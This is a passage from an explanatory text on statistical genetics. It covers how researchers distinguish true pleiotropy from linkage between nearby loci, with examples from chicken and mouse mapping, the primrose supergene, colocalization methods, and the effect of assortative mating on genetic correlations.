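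Unnoticed selection is the hardest problem to rule out. Experimenters can stop choosing which plants or animals breed, but they can't stop some from dying or failing to reproduce. In the water flea study, about 90% of the isolated females from three lakes founded usable lines, but only about half of those from Warner did. If survival depends on the combination of alleles at two loci, it can renew LD during the experiment and make the correlation look pleiotropic. If survival depends on a single pleiotropic locus, it can change the allele frequencies there and weaken the correlation, which then looks like LD. Breeding from the same number of offspring per plant removes selection through fertility, but not through the death of seeds and seedlings. Replicate populations guard against chance, but not against selection that affects every population in the same greenhouse.

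## Fine mapping in experimental crosses

Geneticists follow the correlation in a whole population in a random mating experiment, but in fine mapping they look for individual offspring in which recombination has separated two stretches of DNA, and check whether the traits have separated too. They cross two lines that differ in both traits, locate the QTL for each trait, check whether the locations coincide, and breed more recombinants to narrow the region. Finally, they replace one allele in an otherwise identical genome and measure both traits again. Only this last step shows directly that a particular piece of DNA affects both traits, but many claims of pleiotropy rest on the earlier steps.

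### From a cross to a QTL

Suppose one inbred line of chickens has large combs and lays many eggs, while another has small combs and lays few. Crossing the two lines produces the F1 generation, whose members each carry one set of chromosomes from each line. Geneticists can then mate the F1 birds with one of the parental lines (a backcross) or with each other (to produce the F2 generation). Each gamete from an F1 bird contains long blocks of DNA from one line or the other, because paired chromosomes swap segments at only a few points, called crossovers.

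The researchers then read markers, which are sites where the DNA of the two lines differs. At each position they compare the offspring that inherited one line's allele with those that inherited the other's. The usual measure is the LOD score, the base-10 logarithm of how many times more probable the data are with a QTL at that position than without one. The score peaks near the causal locus.

The peak is broad because nearby markers are almost always inherited with the locus. Geneticists measure distance along a chromosome in centimorgans (cM), and over short distances 1 cM corresponds to a recombination fraction of 0.01. In a backcross with 200 offspring, recombination will separate a marker 5 cM away from the locus in about ten animals, and a marker 1 cM away in about two. Because trait values are noisy, two animals are too few to show which position is right. Researchers therefore report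 an interval, such as all positions where the LOD score is within 1.8 of its maximum.

### Why coinciding peaks prove little

Wright, Rubin and colleagues (2010), in *The genetic architecture of domestication in the chicken*, complain that geneticists often call QTL pleiotropic because their intervals overlap, without any formal test. Intervals can easily overlap by chance. Suppose two traits each have five unrelated QTL on a genome of 1,500 cM, all with intervals 20 cM wide. An interval for one trait overlaps an interval for the other if their centres are less than 20 cM apart, and the probability of this is about 2.7%. There are 25 such pairs, so the chance of at least one overlap is roughly even. Real maps can be far more crowded. The rice database that *A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* analyzes contains 8,216 QTL for 236 traits on a map of 1,537 cM, more than five per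 cM.

The genetic correlation does not help much either. The backcross formula given earlier, 1 − 2c, gives a correlation of 0.90 for two loci with c = 0.05, compared with 1 for a single pleiotropic locus. Few studies are precise enough to tell these values apart. With two loci per trait, even this small difference disappears. The same article works through an example with four loci in a row, which affect traits 1, 2, 1 and 2 in that order. All the effects are the same size, but the first locus for each trait raises it and the second lowers it.

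| Distances between neighbouring loci (cM) | Pleiotropic loci | Genetic correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 1 | None | 0.82 |
| 2, 2, 2 | None | 0.48 |
| 3, 1, 3 | None | 0.22 |
| 2, 0, 2 | One (the middle two coincide) | About 0 |

The only case with a pleiotropic locus has the weakest correlation.

### Testing one QTL against two

*Multiple trait analysis of genetic mapping for quantitative trait loci* (Jiang and Zeng, 1995) presents a formal test that compares one pleiotropic QTL with several nearby QTL that each affect one trait. Jiang and Zeng intended the test for plant and animal breeders.

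With two traits, let x be the position of the QTL for trait 1 and y the position of the QTL for trait 2. The computer tries every pair of positions in the region and calculates the likelihood L(x, y), the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting model with the QTL at those positions. On a square grid of all the pairs, the pleiotropic models lie on the diagonal, where x = y. The test compares the highest likelihood anywhere on the grid with the highest one on the diagonal. Boehm, Chesler and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Pleiotropy vs. Separate QTL in Multiparental Populations*, write the statistic as:

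LOD = log₁₀ [max L(x, y) / max L(x, x)]

This improvement is never negative, because the search over the whole grid includes the diagonal. Two positions will usually fit a little better than one even if there is only a single pleiotropic locus. Pleiotropy is the null hypothesis, and the researcher rejects it only if the improvement is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

How large the test statistic must be to reject pleiotropy depends on the method. Jiang and Zeng compared it with a standard chi-square distribution, but Boehm and colleagues point out that this doesn't account for the search over many pairs of positions. They instead simulate data from the best-fitting pleiotropic model, repeat the whole search on each simulated data set, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the one from the real data.

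Whether the P value comes from simulations or from the chi-square distribution can change the conclusion. Boehm and colleagues applied their test to 261 mice descended from eight founder strains. One trait was how long a mouse tolerated a hot plate, a measure of pain tolerance, and the other was how much time it spent in the light half of a box, a measure of anxiety. Both had a QTL on chromosome 8, with peaks near 58 and 55 cM. The test statistic was 1.2, meaning the best two-locus model made the data about 16 times as probable as the best pleiotropic model. The simulations gave a P value of 0.11, too high to reject pleiotropy, but the chi-square distribution would have given about 0.02.

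If a single locus with only two functional versions affected both traits, founder strains that share a version should resemble each other in both. But the alleles from WSB and PWK were associated with a lot of time in the light, while the alleles that stood out in the hot plate results came from CAST and NZO. Boehm and colleagues take this as further support for two loci. It is suggestive, but a single gene with several different mutations could produce the same pattern.

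The test works best when loci are far apart. *Multiple Traits & Multiple Environments*, a set of course notes by Broman, Churchill and colleagues (2003), reproduces one of Jiang and Zeng's examples, which has a pleiotropic QTL at 54 cM and two separate QTL at 114 and 128 cM. The 14 cM between the separate QTL is a wide gap. In simulations based on the DNA of 479 mice, Boehm and colleagues had high power to detect separate loci only if the effects were large and the loci were more than 1 cM apart.

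*CLIP Test* introduced a faster method, named for "close linkage versus pleiotropism", which correlates the markers' apparent effects on two traits. A marker's apparent effect is the QTL's effect multiplied by the share of it that the marker picks up through LD. Suppose four markers pick up 20%, 60%, 90% and 50% of the effect of a QTL that adds two units to trait 1 and one unit to trait 2. Their apparent effects are 0.4, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.0 on trait 1 and half as large on trait 2, so the squared correlation across markers is 1. If a different QTL affects trait 2 and the markers pick up 50%, 90%, 60% and 20% of its effect, the squared correlation is only 0.08.

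Sampling error also lowers the correlation under pleiotropy. The test therefore calculates the minimum squared correlation possible under pleiotropy. *Genome wide association analysis on semen volume and milk yield*, which applies the test to goats, explains that it rejects pleiotropy if the observed value falls below that minimum multiplied by a safety factor. In simulations, the test detected 68% of closely linked pairs, compared with 43% for checking whether the intervals overlapped, and both methods wrongly rejected pleiotropy 4% of the time. But when two loci almost never recombine, every marker captures the same share of both effects, so neither this test nor Jiang and Zeng's can separate the loci.

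### How low power favours pleiotropy

Because pleiotropy is the null hypothesis in both tests, a study with too little data will usually fail to reject it. Schulthess, Reif and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *The roles of pleiotropy and close linkage as revealed by association mapping*, which applied Jiang and Zeng's test to 372 wheat varieties instead of a cross. They found 345 markers associated with both grain yield and at least one related trait, such as plant height or grain weight. They could test 224 of them, and rejected pleiotropy for three.

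The other 221 are not necessarily pleiotropic, because the test can miss linked loci. When Schulthess and colleagues simulated pairs of linked loci in the same varieties, the test detected between 3% and 58% of the pairs. Power was lowest for rare alleles, small effects and strong LD. For the smallest simulated effects, which explained 5% of the genetic variation in each trait, power was between 3% and 35%. Most of the real markers explained less than 1%. The researchers suspect that their results overstate pleiotropy.

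Suppose half of 1,000 tested markers are pleiotropic and half reflect linked loci. If the test wrongly rejects pleiotropy for 5% of the pleiotropic markers and correctly rejects it for 10% of the linked ones, 475 pleiotropic markers and 450 linked ones will pass. A marker that passes has a 51% chance of being pleiotropic, compared with 50% before the test.

The three rejections aren't convincing either. If all 224 markers had been pleiotropic, an error rate of 5% would have produced about 11 rejections by chance. Getting only three suggests that the test rejected less often on the real data than its nominal error rate implies. One likely reason is that it considered only markers in fairly strong LD with the one under study. Sometimes there was just one of these, as with the dwarfing gene *Rht-B1*, which left very few pairs of positions to try. Decades of breeding research on short wheat are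 a much better reason to believe that *Rht-B1* is pleiotropic than this analysis, which Schulthess and colleagues say confirmed it.

The mapping found about eight independent associations with both yield and plant height, which the traits' genetic correlation of only 0.08 had hidden. Half of these associations affected the two traits in the same direction and half in opposite directions.

Other studies reject pleiotropy far more often. *Deciphering mechanisms underlying the genetic variation of general production and liver quality*, a study of overfed ducks, applied the CLIP test to 66 pairs of traits. It obtained a result for 37 pairs and rejected pleiotropy in 57% of those (21 pairs), compared with 1% in wheat. The difference probably comes more from the tests, the markers and the distances between loci than from how genes work in ducks and wheat.

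### The cost of resolution

More recombinants would help, but they become rare as the distance shrinks. The chance that none of n gametes has a crossover between two sites is (1 − c)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one, this has to equal 0.05, so:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − c) ≈ 3/c

The table converts c into DNA letters at 350,000 letters per cM, the average for chickens given in *A Sexual Ornament in Chickens Is Affected by Pleiotropic Alleles at HAO1* (Johnsson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2012).

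| Recombination fraction c | Approximate distance in chicken DNA (letters) | Gametes for a 95% chance of one crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,750,000 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 350,000 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 35,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 3,500 | About 30,000 |

A backcross animal supplies one useful gamete and an F2 animal supplies two, so a c of 0.0001 requires about 30,000 backcross animals or 15,000 F2 animals. Separating two adjacent DNA letters requires about 100 million gametes. Researchers can reduce the work by using cheap DNA tests to screen seeds or young animals with a marker on each side of the region, then raising only the recombinants. A single recombinant animal is rarely enough because its trait values are too noisy, so researchers usually have to breed from it and measure many descendants.

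Researchers can also accumulate recombinants by breeding a cross for several more generations, which is called an advanced intercross. In the F2, two loci with a c of 0.05 that each affect a different trait give a genetic correlation of 0.90. Six more rounds of random mating reduce it to 0.66 by the F8, while a single pleiotropic locus still gives 1. *Genetical genomics of growth in a chicken model* describes an intercross that began with one Red Junglefowl rooster, the wild form of the chicken, and three White Leghorn hens. By the F8, mapping resolution had improved about fourfold.

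### Domestication traits in chickens

Domestic chickens differ from junglefowl in many ways, including their larger combs, denser bones and higher egg production. Wright and colleagues mapped such traits in a large F2 cross and found that most of them mapped to 11 tight blocks of the genome. They describe each block as a pleiotropic core surrounded by more loosely linked loci. But an F2 has had only one round of recombination between the two lines' chromosomes, so a "core" could still contain many genes.

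Johnsson and colleagues used the advanced intercross to examine one region more closely. The interval for comb size on chromosome 3 was nine million DNA letters long in the F2 and 400,000 in the F8, where it contained two neighbouring genes, *HAO1* and *BMP2*. A weaker QTL for medullary bone, which supplies calcium for eggshells, peaked at the same place. The F2 and F8 comb intervals overlap only at their ends, at markers less than 100 letters apart. The locus could lie exactly there, but the broad F2 peak may also have merged the effects of several loci.

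The activity of both genes was associated with comb size in 41 males. In bone from 20 females, only *HAO1* activity was associated with the amount of medullary bone, and Johnsson and colleagues call the bone tests less conclusive. They describe the result as "pleiotropy (or extremely close linkage)" and want functional experiments on both genes. If one gene affected the comb and the other affected bone, the result would reflect LD between neighbouring genes. *HAO1* is the better candidate for a pleiotropic gene, but correlations between gene activity and traits in so few birds are weak evidence. Wright (2015), in *The genetic architecture of domestication in animals*, still considered it unclear whether the clusters of domestication genes were pleiotropic or linked.

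### Replacing one allele

The traditional way to isolate an allele is to create a near-isogenic line. Breeders cross a donor with a standard line, then repeatedly cross the offspring back to the standard line, each time keeping those that carry the donor's allele at the chosen locus. The share of the unlinked genome that carries a donor copy halves with each backcross, falling to about 1.6% after six. Donor DNA around the chosen locus is harder to remove, and on average about 17 cM remains on each side, which in chickens would be nearly six million base pairs. Unless breeders use markers to pick offspring with crossovers close to the locus, comparing the new line with the standard one tests a large block of genes.

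With several donors, researchers can also compare different alleles. *Genetic Analysis of Kernel Traits in Maize-Teosinte Introgression Populations* analyzes maize lines that carry segments from teosinte, the wild ancestor of maize. Where the QTL for two kernel traits overlapped, the researchers tested whether the introduced alleles' effects on the two traits were correlated. A correlation favours pleiotropy, since there is no particular reason to expect the effects of alleles at two separate loci to match in strength. It doesn't show whether one DNA change or several within the same gene were responsible.

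The most direct method is to change only one gene or DNA letter, as yeast geneticists do when they swap genes between strains. If both traits change, LD with a neighbouring gene cannot explain it. But the replacement has to match the natural difference. Destroying a gene affects every trait that depends on it, while the alleles found in a population may alter only one of its functions.

### Several mutations in one mouse gene

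Deer mice on the pale dunes of the Nebraska Sand Hills are lighter than deer mice on the dark soil nearby, which makes them harder for predators to see. Hopi Hoekstra's laboratory at Harvard had traced much of the difference to a gene called *Agouti*. The pale mice have lighter backs and bellies, a higher boundary between the back and belly colors, and a less distinct tail stripe, so *Agouti* looked like a clear case of pleiotropy.

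The laboratory then measured five colour traits in 91 wild mice from the edge of the dunes and sequenced a region of 185,000 DNA letters around *Agouti*. Wild mice have an advantage over a laboratory cross because recombination has been shuffling their DNA for thousands of generations. LD in this region was weak beyond about 3,000 letters. Each trait was associated with its own set of DNA changes, which explained between 16% and 53% of the variation in that trait. Only one change, a deletion of one amino acid from the protein, was associated with two traits, belly colour and the tail stripe.

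Whether this is pleiotropy therefore depends on the unit of analysis. The region and the gene affect all five traits, but most of the DNA changes seem to affect only one. Geneticists call linkage between changes in the same gene intragenic linkage. In an account published by Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology, the laboratory says that the large-effect gene "fractionates" into several mutations with smaller and more specific effects. The researchers add that they might have drawn several wrong conclusions about adaptation if they had analyzed only the gene as a whole.

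The evidence that each change affects only one trait is weaker than the evidence that several changes are involved. The study tested 466 variable sites, so an association had to be strong to pass the corrected threshold. With 91 mice, a change that explained 5% of the variation in a second trait would have passed only about 4% of the time, so some of the apparently specific mutations could have modest effects on other traits. The traits were only weakly correlated in these mice, which makes large shared effects less likely, though shared effects in opposite directions could cancel out in the correlation.

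The amino-acid deletion is the best candidate for a pleiotropic change. Science Trends' *Evolution In Action* describes follow-up experiments in which the deletion reduced pigment by weakening the agouti protein's interaction with a receptor called attractin. To establish pleiotropy, an experiment would have to introduce the deletion alone and measure both the belly and the tail stripe.

### A supergene in primroses

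Primroses come in two forms. Pin flowers have a long style (the stalk that carries the pollen-receiving stigma) and low anthers, while thrum flowers have a short style and high anthers. Pollen from each form efficiently fertilizes only the other form. Plants inherit these traits together through a supergene. *Distinct genomic architectures but the same gene underlie the convergent evolution* (Potente, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) defines a supergene as a region without recombination whose genes jointly control several traits that work together.

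*Presence versus absence of CYP734A50 underlies the style-length dimorphism in primroses* (Huu, Kappel and colleagues, 2016) describes the classic model, in which the supergene contains five tightly linked genes that control style length, anther height, pollen size, and male and female compatibility. A few primroses have both a long style and high anthers and can fertilize themselves. The model could explain them as the result of a rare crossover that combined the pin alleles for style length and female compatibility with the thrum alleles for the other three traits.

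Huu and colleagues identified the gene for style length, *CYP734A50*. In cowslips, a species of primrose, all 154 thrum plants they tested had the gene, and none of the 151 pins did. When they used a virus to reduce the gene's activity in thrum plants of another species, *Primula forbesii*, two plants grew longer styles. The results still seemed to fit the classic model, because some garden primroses with a damaged copy of the gene had long styles but apparently couldn't fertilize themselves. This suggested that a separate gene controlled female compatibility.

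*Female self-incompatibility type in heterostylous Primula is determined by the brassinosteroid-inactivating cytochrome* (2022) found that one gene controls both style length and female incompatibility type. Inactivating *CYP734A50* in thrum flowers gave them long styles that responded to pollen as pin styles do. The gene breaks down brassinosteroids, hormones that make cells elongate, and treating thrum flowers with extra hormone had the same effect. This explains the self-fertile plants without a crossover, because a thrum that loses *CYP734A50* has a pin-type style and thrum-type pollen, which are compatible. The garden primroses are still hard to reconcile with this account, although they belong to different species from the one in the experiment.

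Fine mapping cannot separate the effects of the genes in the primrose supergene, however many plants researchers grow. The supergene is present on one chromosome of a thrum plant and missing from the other, so it has no counterpart to recombine with. Geneticists therefore had to switch off individual genes to learn what each one does.

The evidence also supports other parts of the classic model. According to *Genomic analyses elucidate S‐locus evolution in response to intra‐specific losses of distyly*, silencing a second gene, *GLO*, lowers the anthers of thrum flowers, but the flowers still cannot fertilize themselves. The supergene thus combines a pleiotropic gene with at least one linked gene that has a separate effect. Potente and colleagues count four core genes in primroses, and biologists have established the functions of only these two.

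## Association studies in human populations

Geneticists cannot cross people or make them mate at random, so for human traits they rely mainly on genome-wide association studies (GWAS). A GWAS tests one variant at a time by regressing the trait on the number of copies each person carries. The variant is usually a single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a single DNA letter that differs between people. The slope divided by its standard error is the variant's z-score. Because a GWAS tests millions of variants, researchers usually require a P value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to an absolute z-score above 5.45.

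Research groups rarely share people's DNA records, but they often publish summary statistics, which are the slope, standard error and P value of every variant. Researchers therefore usually have to decide from two lists of z-scores, one per trait, whether the same variants affect both.

### Spurious pleiotropy

Suppose a causal variant has an expected z-score of 10. A harmless neighbour whose copy number has a correlation r of 0.95 with it has an expected z-score of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so both easily pass the threshold. Now let variant A affect only trait 1 and its neighbour B affect only trait 2:

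| Variant | Expected z-score, trait 1 | Expected z-score, trait 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.5 |
| B | 9.5 | 10 |

Anyone who simply counts significant associations will call both variants pleiotropic, although neither is.

Larger samples make this mistake more common. When the causal variant has a z-score of 10, a neighbour needs a correlation of at least 0.55 with it (an r² of 0.30) to pass the threshold. Z-scores grow with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample raises the causal variant's z-score to 20, and a correlation of 0.27 (an r² of 0.07) is then enough. The simulated false-positive rates given earlier came from samples of only 1,000 people.

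The ranking of the z-scores contains some information, since A should have the higher z-score for trait 1 and B for trait 2. The expected gap is only 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05), or 0.32, so A ranks first for trait 1 about 94% of the time. This falls to 76% if the correlation is 0.99, and real regions often contain dozens of such neighbours.

### Colocalization

Colocalization methods use the z-scores of all variants in a region instead of just the top ones. Giambartolomei, Vukcevic and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian Test for Colocalisation between Pairs of Genetic Association Studies*, introduced one of the most widely used methods, coloc. It assumes that the region contains at most one causal variant for each trait, which leaves five hypotheses:

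- H0: the region affects neither trait.
- H1: it affects only trait 1.
- H2: it affects only trait 2.
- H3: it affects both traits through different variants.
- H4: it affects both traits through the same variant.

The calculation starts with a Bayes factor for each variant and trait, which measures how much more probable the data are if the variant is associated with the trait than if it is not. In a large sample, the Bayes factor is roughly proportional to exp(z²/2). Call it B₁(i) for variant i and trait 1, and B₂(i) for trait 2. The support for H3 and H4 is then:

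H3: p₁p₂ Σ B₁(i)B₂(j), over all pairs of different variants

H4: p₁₂ Σ B₁(i)B₂(i), over all single variants

The prior probabilities that a given variant affects only trait 1, only trait 2, or both are p₁, p₂ and p₁₂. *Mapping eQTLs with RNA-seq reveals novel susceptibility genes* lists the original settings, which were 1 in 10,000 for p₁ and p₂ and 1 in a million for p₁₂. The software's default for p₁₂ is now 1 in 100,000. Dividing each hypothesis's support by the total for all five gives its posterior probability. *Efficient candidate drug target discovery through proteogenomics in a Scottish cohort*, for example, uses the current defaults and declares colocalization when the posterior probability of H4 is above 0.8.

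In the example with A and B, exp((10² − 9.5²)/2) is about 131, so A's Bayes factor for trait 1 is 131 times B's, and the reverse holds for trait 2. Up to a common factor, the posterior weights are 10⁻⁸ × (131² + 1) = 0.00017 for H3 and 10⁻⁵ × (131 + 131) = 0.0026 for H4. The posterior probability of a shared variant is therefore 94%, even though the traits have different causal variants. The table gives other cases, using expected z-scores and ignoring all other variants.

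| Truth | z-score of causal variant | Correlation of A and B | p₁₂ | Posterior for a shared variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 10 | 0.95 | 10⁻⁵ | 94% |
| Separate | 10 | 0.95 | 10⁻⁶ | 60% |
| Separate | 20 | 0.95 | 10⁻⁵ | Below 0.1% |
| Separate | 20 | 0.99 | 10⁻⁵ | 97% |
| Shared | 10 | 0.95 | 10⁻⁵ | Above 99.9% |

Larger samples help colocalization, although they make simple counting less reliable. But when the correlation between two variants is 0.99, even a z-score of 20 is not enough to tell them apart.

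With very strong LD, the result depends largely on the prior. Giambartolomei and colleagues found this at *ANGPTL3*, where 98 variants were strongly associated and the posterior for H4 fell from 91% to 49% when they changed the prior. If n variants are in perfect LD, all their Bayes factors are equal, so the z-scores don't help distinguish H4 from H3. There are n ways for the traits to share a causal variant and n(n − 1) ways for them to have separate ones, so the odds of H4 against H3 are p₁₂ / ((n − 1)p₁p₂). For 98 variants, this gives a posterior of 91% with p₁₂ = 10⁻⁵ and 51% with p₁₂ = 10⁻⁶, close to the reported figures. Wallace (2020), in *Eliciting priors and relaxing the single causal variant assumption in colocalisation analyses*, found that most users leave the default priors unchanged, and recommends checking how much the result depends on them.

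Coloc has an advantage over the tests used in crosses, where a lack of data favours pleiotropy. If the data are weak, coloc puts most of the posterior probability on H0, H1 and H2, so the researcher can see that the study lacked power. In simulations with 2,000 people, Giambartolomei and colleagues found that a shared variant had to explain close to 2% of a trait's variance, which is a lot for a single variant, before the method detected it reliably.

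They also applied coloc to gene activity in 966 liver samples and blood lipids in more than 100,000 people, treating each gene's activity as a trait. Coloc supported 26 of the 38 matches that an earlier study had reported between lipid-associated variants and gene activity. For six genes, such as *SYPL2*, the data strongly favoured separate variants.

The result for *SYPL2* also shows how much the conclusion can depend on assuming a single causal variant. The variant most strongly associated with the gene's activity did not match the signal for LDL cholesterol. Adjusting for that variant revealed a second signal for the gene's activity, which matched the LDL signal with a posterior probability of 99%. In simulations where one variant affected both traits and another affected only gene activity, the posterior probability exceeded 0.9 for a shared variant about half the time and for separate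 variants about a quarter of the time.

Wallace later built this adjustment into coloc. *A more accurate method for colocalisation analysis allowing for multiple causal variants* combines coloc with SuSiE, a fine-mapping method that splits a region's associations into separate signals. The combined method needs the correlations between all the variants, which the original coloc did not. *SharePro* presents another method for several causal variants. Pullin and Wallace (2025), in *Variant-specific priors clarify colocalisation analysis*, drop the assumption that every variant in the region is equally likely to be causal. For gene activity, for example, giving variants near the start of the gene a higher prior improved the results.

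Data from several populations can also help, because two variants that almost always occur together in one population may be less correlated in another. *Multi-ancestry colocalization approaches* compares methods for such data in four simulated regions with two shared variants. A version of coloc combined with SuSiEx, the multi-population form of SuSiE, found colocalization more often than the alternatives in all four.

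### What genetic correlations leave out

LD score regression estimates the genetic correlation of two traits across the whole genome. A variant's LD score, ℓ, is the sum of its r² with all variants around it. Variants with high LD scores pick up the effects of more neighbours. If the traits' genetic effects tend to agree, the product of a variant's two z-scores should therefore rise with ℓ:

E(z₁z₂) = ℓρ√(N₁N₂)/M + constant

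N₁ and N₂ are the sample sizes, M is the number of variants and ρ is the genetic covariance. The constant accounts for the effect of people being in both studies.

This adjusts for how much LD surrounds each variant, but it does not show whether the traits share causal variants. If A affects both traits in the example, the products of the z-scores are 100 at A and 90 at B. If A affects one trait and B the other, both products are 95, so the total is still 190. Across the whole genome, the contributions of pairs like the second would tend to cancel out if their effects on the two traits had the same direction in some regions and opposite directions in others. Local LD is therefore unlikely to explain a strong genetic correlation unless something aligns the directions of these effects.

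Local genetic correlation methods make a similar estimate for one region at a time, so that positive and negative correlations in different regions do not cancel. They still don't establish whether a region's correlation comes from one variant or two. *Exploring Similarities and Differences Between Methods* therefore uses the local method LAVA to find correlated regions and then applies coloc to them.

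### Assortative mating

People's choice of partners can align the directions. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* reports that people with higher IQs tended to have taller partners (a correlation of 0.18 for women's IQs and 0.11 for men's), a pattern called cross-trait assortative mating. As with the mental health conditions described earlier, the children tend to inherit alleles for both traits, and recombination then brings some of these alleles together in the same gamete.

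Let T be the trans-LD between two loci (the covariance between alleles from different parents), which is zero under random mating. If the choice of partners holds it constant, the earlier formula for the decay of LD becomes:

D′ = (1 − c)D + cT

For unlinked loci, D starts at zero, reaches half of T after one generation and 88% after three. D approaches T whatever the recombination fraction. Veller and Coop explain that, at T, mating creates LD as fast as recombination removes it. Assortative mating can maintain LD across the whole genome, whereas the weak selection in the earlier model had almost no effect on unlinked loci.

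Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates*, simulated two traits whose genetic effects were uncorrelated, with correlations of 0.5 between partners. The true correlation between the traits' genetic values was 0.11 after one generation and 0.24 after three, although no shared genes had caused it. The estimates from LD score regression were about twice as high, at 0.21 and 0.44.

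Border and colleagues measured correlations between partners in 40,697 British and 373,283 Danish couples. Across pairs of traits, these correlations accounted for 74% of the variance in published genetic correlations. But shared genes can also make partners resemble each other across traits. If the same genes affect education and smoking, and people choose partners by education, one partner's education will correlate with the other's smoking. The 74% therefore can't be read as the share of genetic correlation caused by mating. The researchers found that assortment on a single trait fitted their data poorly, but more complicated kinds could produce a similar pattern.

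Their simulations give a more conservative estimate. They started from the observed partner correlations, gave every trait its own causal variants, and compared the resulting genetic correlations with the published ones. On average, mating alone produced about 25% of the published value for the British traits. For six psychiatric disorders it produced 29% after five generations, but this varied widely between pairs of disorders, from 21% for anxiety and depression to 83% for alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia (95% interval 59% to 124%). The correlation between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder was much too large for mating to explain.

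These percentages depend on assumptions about the past, such as constant partner correlations over several generations. *Genetic similarity between relatives* partly supports these assumptions, finding that assortative mating is not recent for most traits. But it also finds that relatives are still becoming more genetically similar for psychosocial traits, so the populations studied have not reached equilibrium for those traits. *A General Approach to Adjusting Genetic Studies for Assortative Mating* replaces the simulations with a mathematical theory in which people can choose partners based on a mixture of known and unknown traits. It refutes some of Border and colleagues' conjectures, but confirms that the inflation does not depend on how many variants are causal or whether they are pleiotropic.

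Researchers can also look for the LD directly. *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* explains that, under random mating, the number of risk alleles on a person's odd-numbered chromosomes does not predict the number on the even-numbered ones. Border and colleagues added up the trait-raising alleles on each set of chromosomes and found that the scores were correlated, both within and across traits. Correlations between partners accounted for 48% of the variation in these correlations.

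The best test so far uses families. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) included the parents' genotypes in each regression, filling in missing ones from those of relatives. A child inherits one of each parent's two alleles at random, independently of what it inherits on other chromosomes. The estimates are therefore free of LD between chromosomes and of most confounding by the family environment. They are less precise, however, because only about half of the genetic variation lies within families.

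The genetic correlation between education and body mass index shrank from −0.29 in the ordinary analysis to −0.07 in the family analysis. Twenty-two pairs of traits had significantly different genetic correlations in the two analyses. Partner correlations explained 41% of the variation in the ordinary genetic correlations and 15% in the family-based ones. Tan and colleagues take this as support for Border and colleagues' hypothesis that assortative mating inflates genetic correlations. However, partner correlations explained only 6.5% of the variation in the difference between the two estimates, and many genetic correlations hardly changed. Assortative mating therefore seems to inflate genetic correlations, but it is probably not the main reason most human traits are genetically correlated. Other confounding, such as parents' effects on their children's environment, may account for part of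 the drop for education.

Family data and colocalization address different kinds of LD. Tan and colleagues' estimates still include the effects of neighbouring variants, because children inherit them together. Colocalization can separate the effects of some neighbouring variants, but it cannot correct for LD between chromosomes. If mating links a variant for trait 1 to many variants for trait 2 elsewhere in the genome, the false association with trait 2 will be strongest at the trait 1 variant itself, and coloc will tend to classify that variant as affecting both traits. In Border and colleagues' simulations, every variant that affected one trait would become significant for the other in a large enough GWAS, though with a weaker apparent effect.

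### Estimates of how common pleiotropy is

*A global overview of pleiotropy and genetic architecture in complex traits* (Watanabe and colleagues, 2019) analyzed more than 4,000 GWAS. *Genetic Pleiotropy in Complex Traits and Diseases* (Xu, Yang and Pei, 2022) reports that this analysis found pleiotropy at 63% of genes and 31% of SNPs. *Large-Scale Analyses of GWAS Identify Five Key Pleiotropic Genes* reports that nearly half of the genes in the GWAS Catalog, a public database of associations, appear pleiotropic.

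The figure for genes is higher partly because two different variants in one gene can each affect a different trait. The figure for SNPs avoids this problem, but LD can still inflate it. If A and B were the only variants in the genome, the SNP count would show 100% pleiotropy, when the true figure is zero. But a GWAS misses many weak effects, which makes the count too low. The 31% is best read as the share of SNPs associated with several traits, which could be higher or lower than the share that affect several traits.

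Removing correlated variants helps only partly. *HOPS*, which scores how many traits a variant is associated with and how strongly, still finds far more pleiotropy than expected by chance after thinning the variants to an r² below 0.1. Most of the excess comes from weak associations that would not pass the usual threshold. Thinning prevents researchers from counting the same signal many times, but each remaining variant still carries the effects of the neighbours they removed. (Many weak effects spread across the genome are also what the omnigenic model predicts.)

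### Testing for strict pleiotropy

Many methods that combine traits only test whether a variant is associated with at least one of them. In *Testing Procedures for Strict Pleiotropy in Genetic Association Studies* (October 2026), Biswas, Chatterjee and Wang presented tests for association with more than one trait, which they call strict pleiotropy.

Biswas and colleagues test whether a variant is associated with every trait in a set by comparing the smallest of its absolute z-scores with the threshold for a single trait. At the usual GWAS threshold, every absolute z-score has to exceed 5.45. The rule needs no correction for the number of traits. If the variant is not associated with all of them, at least one trait is unaffected, and the chance that this trait passes is no higher than the chosen error rate. This holds even if the traits are correlated or the studies include the same people.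 Biswas and colleagues prove that in large samples the rule is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test on individual-level data.

The minimum rule and an older test, PLACO Plus, give different results for a variant near the gene *GMNC*. In an analysis of two spinal-fluid markers of Alzheimer's disease, the variant had a P value of 2.7 × 10⁻²⁸ for phosphorylated tau but only 0.019 for amyloid beta. PLACO Plus multiplies the two z-scores, so one very strong association can make up for a weak one, and it classified the variant as pleiotropic. The minimum rule does not classify it as pleiotropic, because the amyloid z-score is only about 2.3.

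To test whether a variant is associated with at least r of K traits, Biswas and colleagues sort its P values from smallest to largest and test them in stages. A variant passes stage r if its r-th smallest P value is below α / (q(K − r + 1)), where α is the permitted error rate and q is the number of variants still being tested. With a million variants, five traits and an α of 0.05, a variant's smallest P value must be below 10⁻⁸ to pass the first stage. If 1,000 variants pass, the second smallest P value only has to be below 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ in the next stage.

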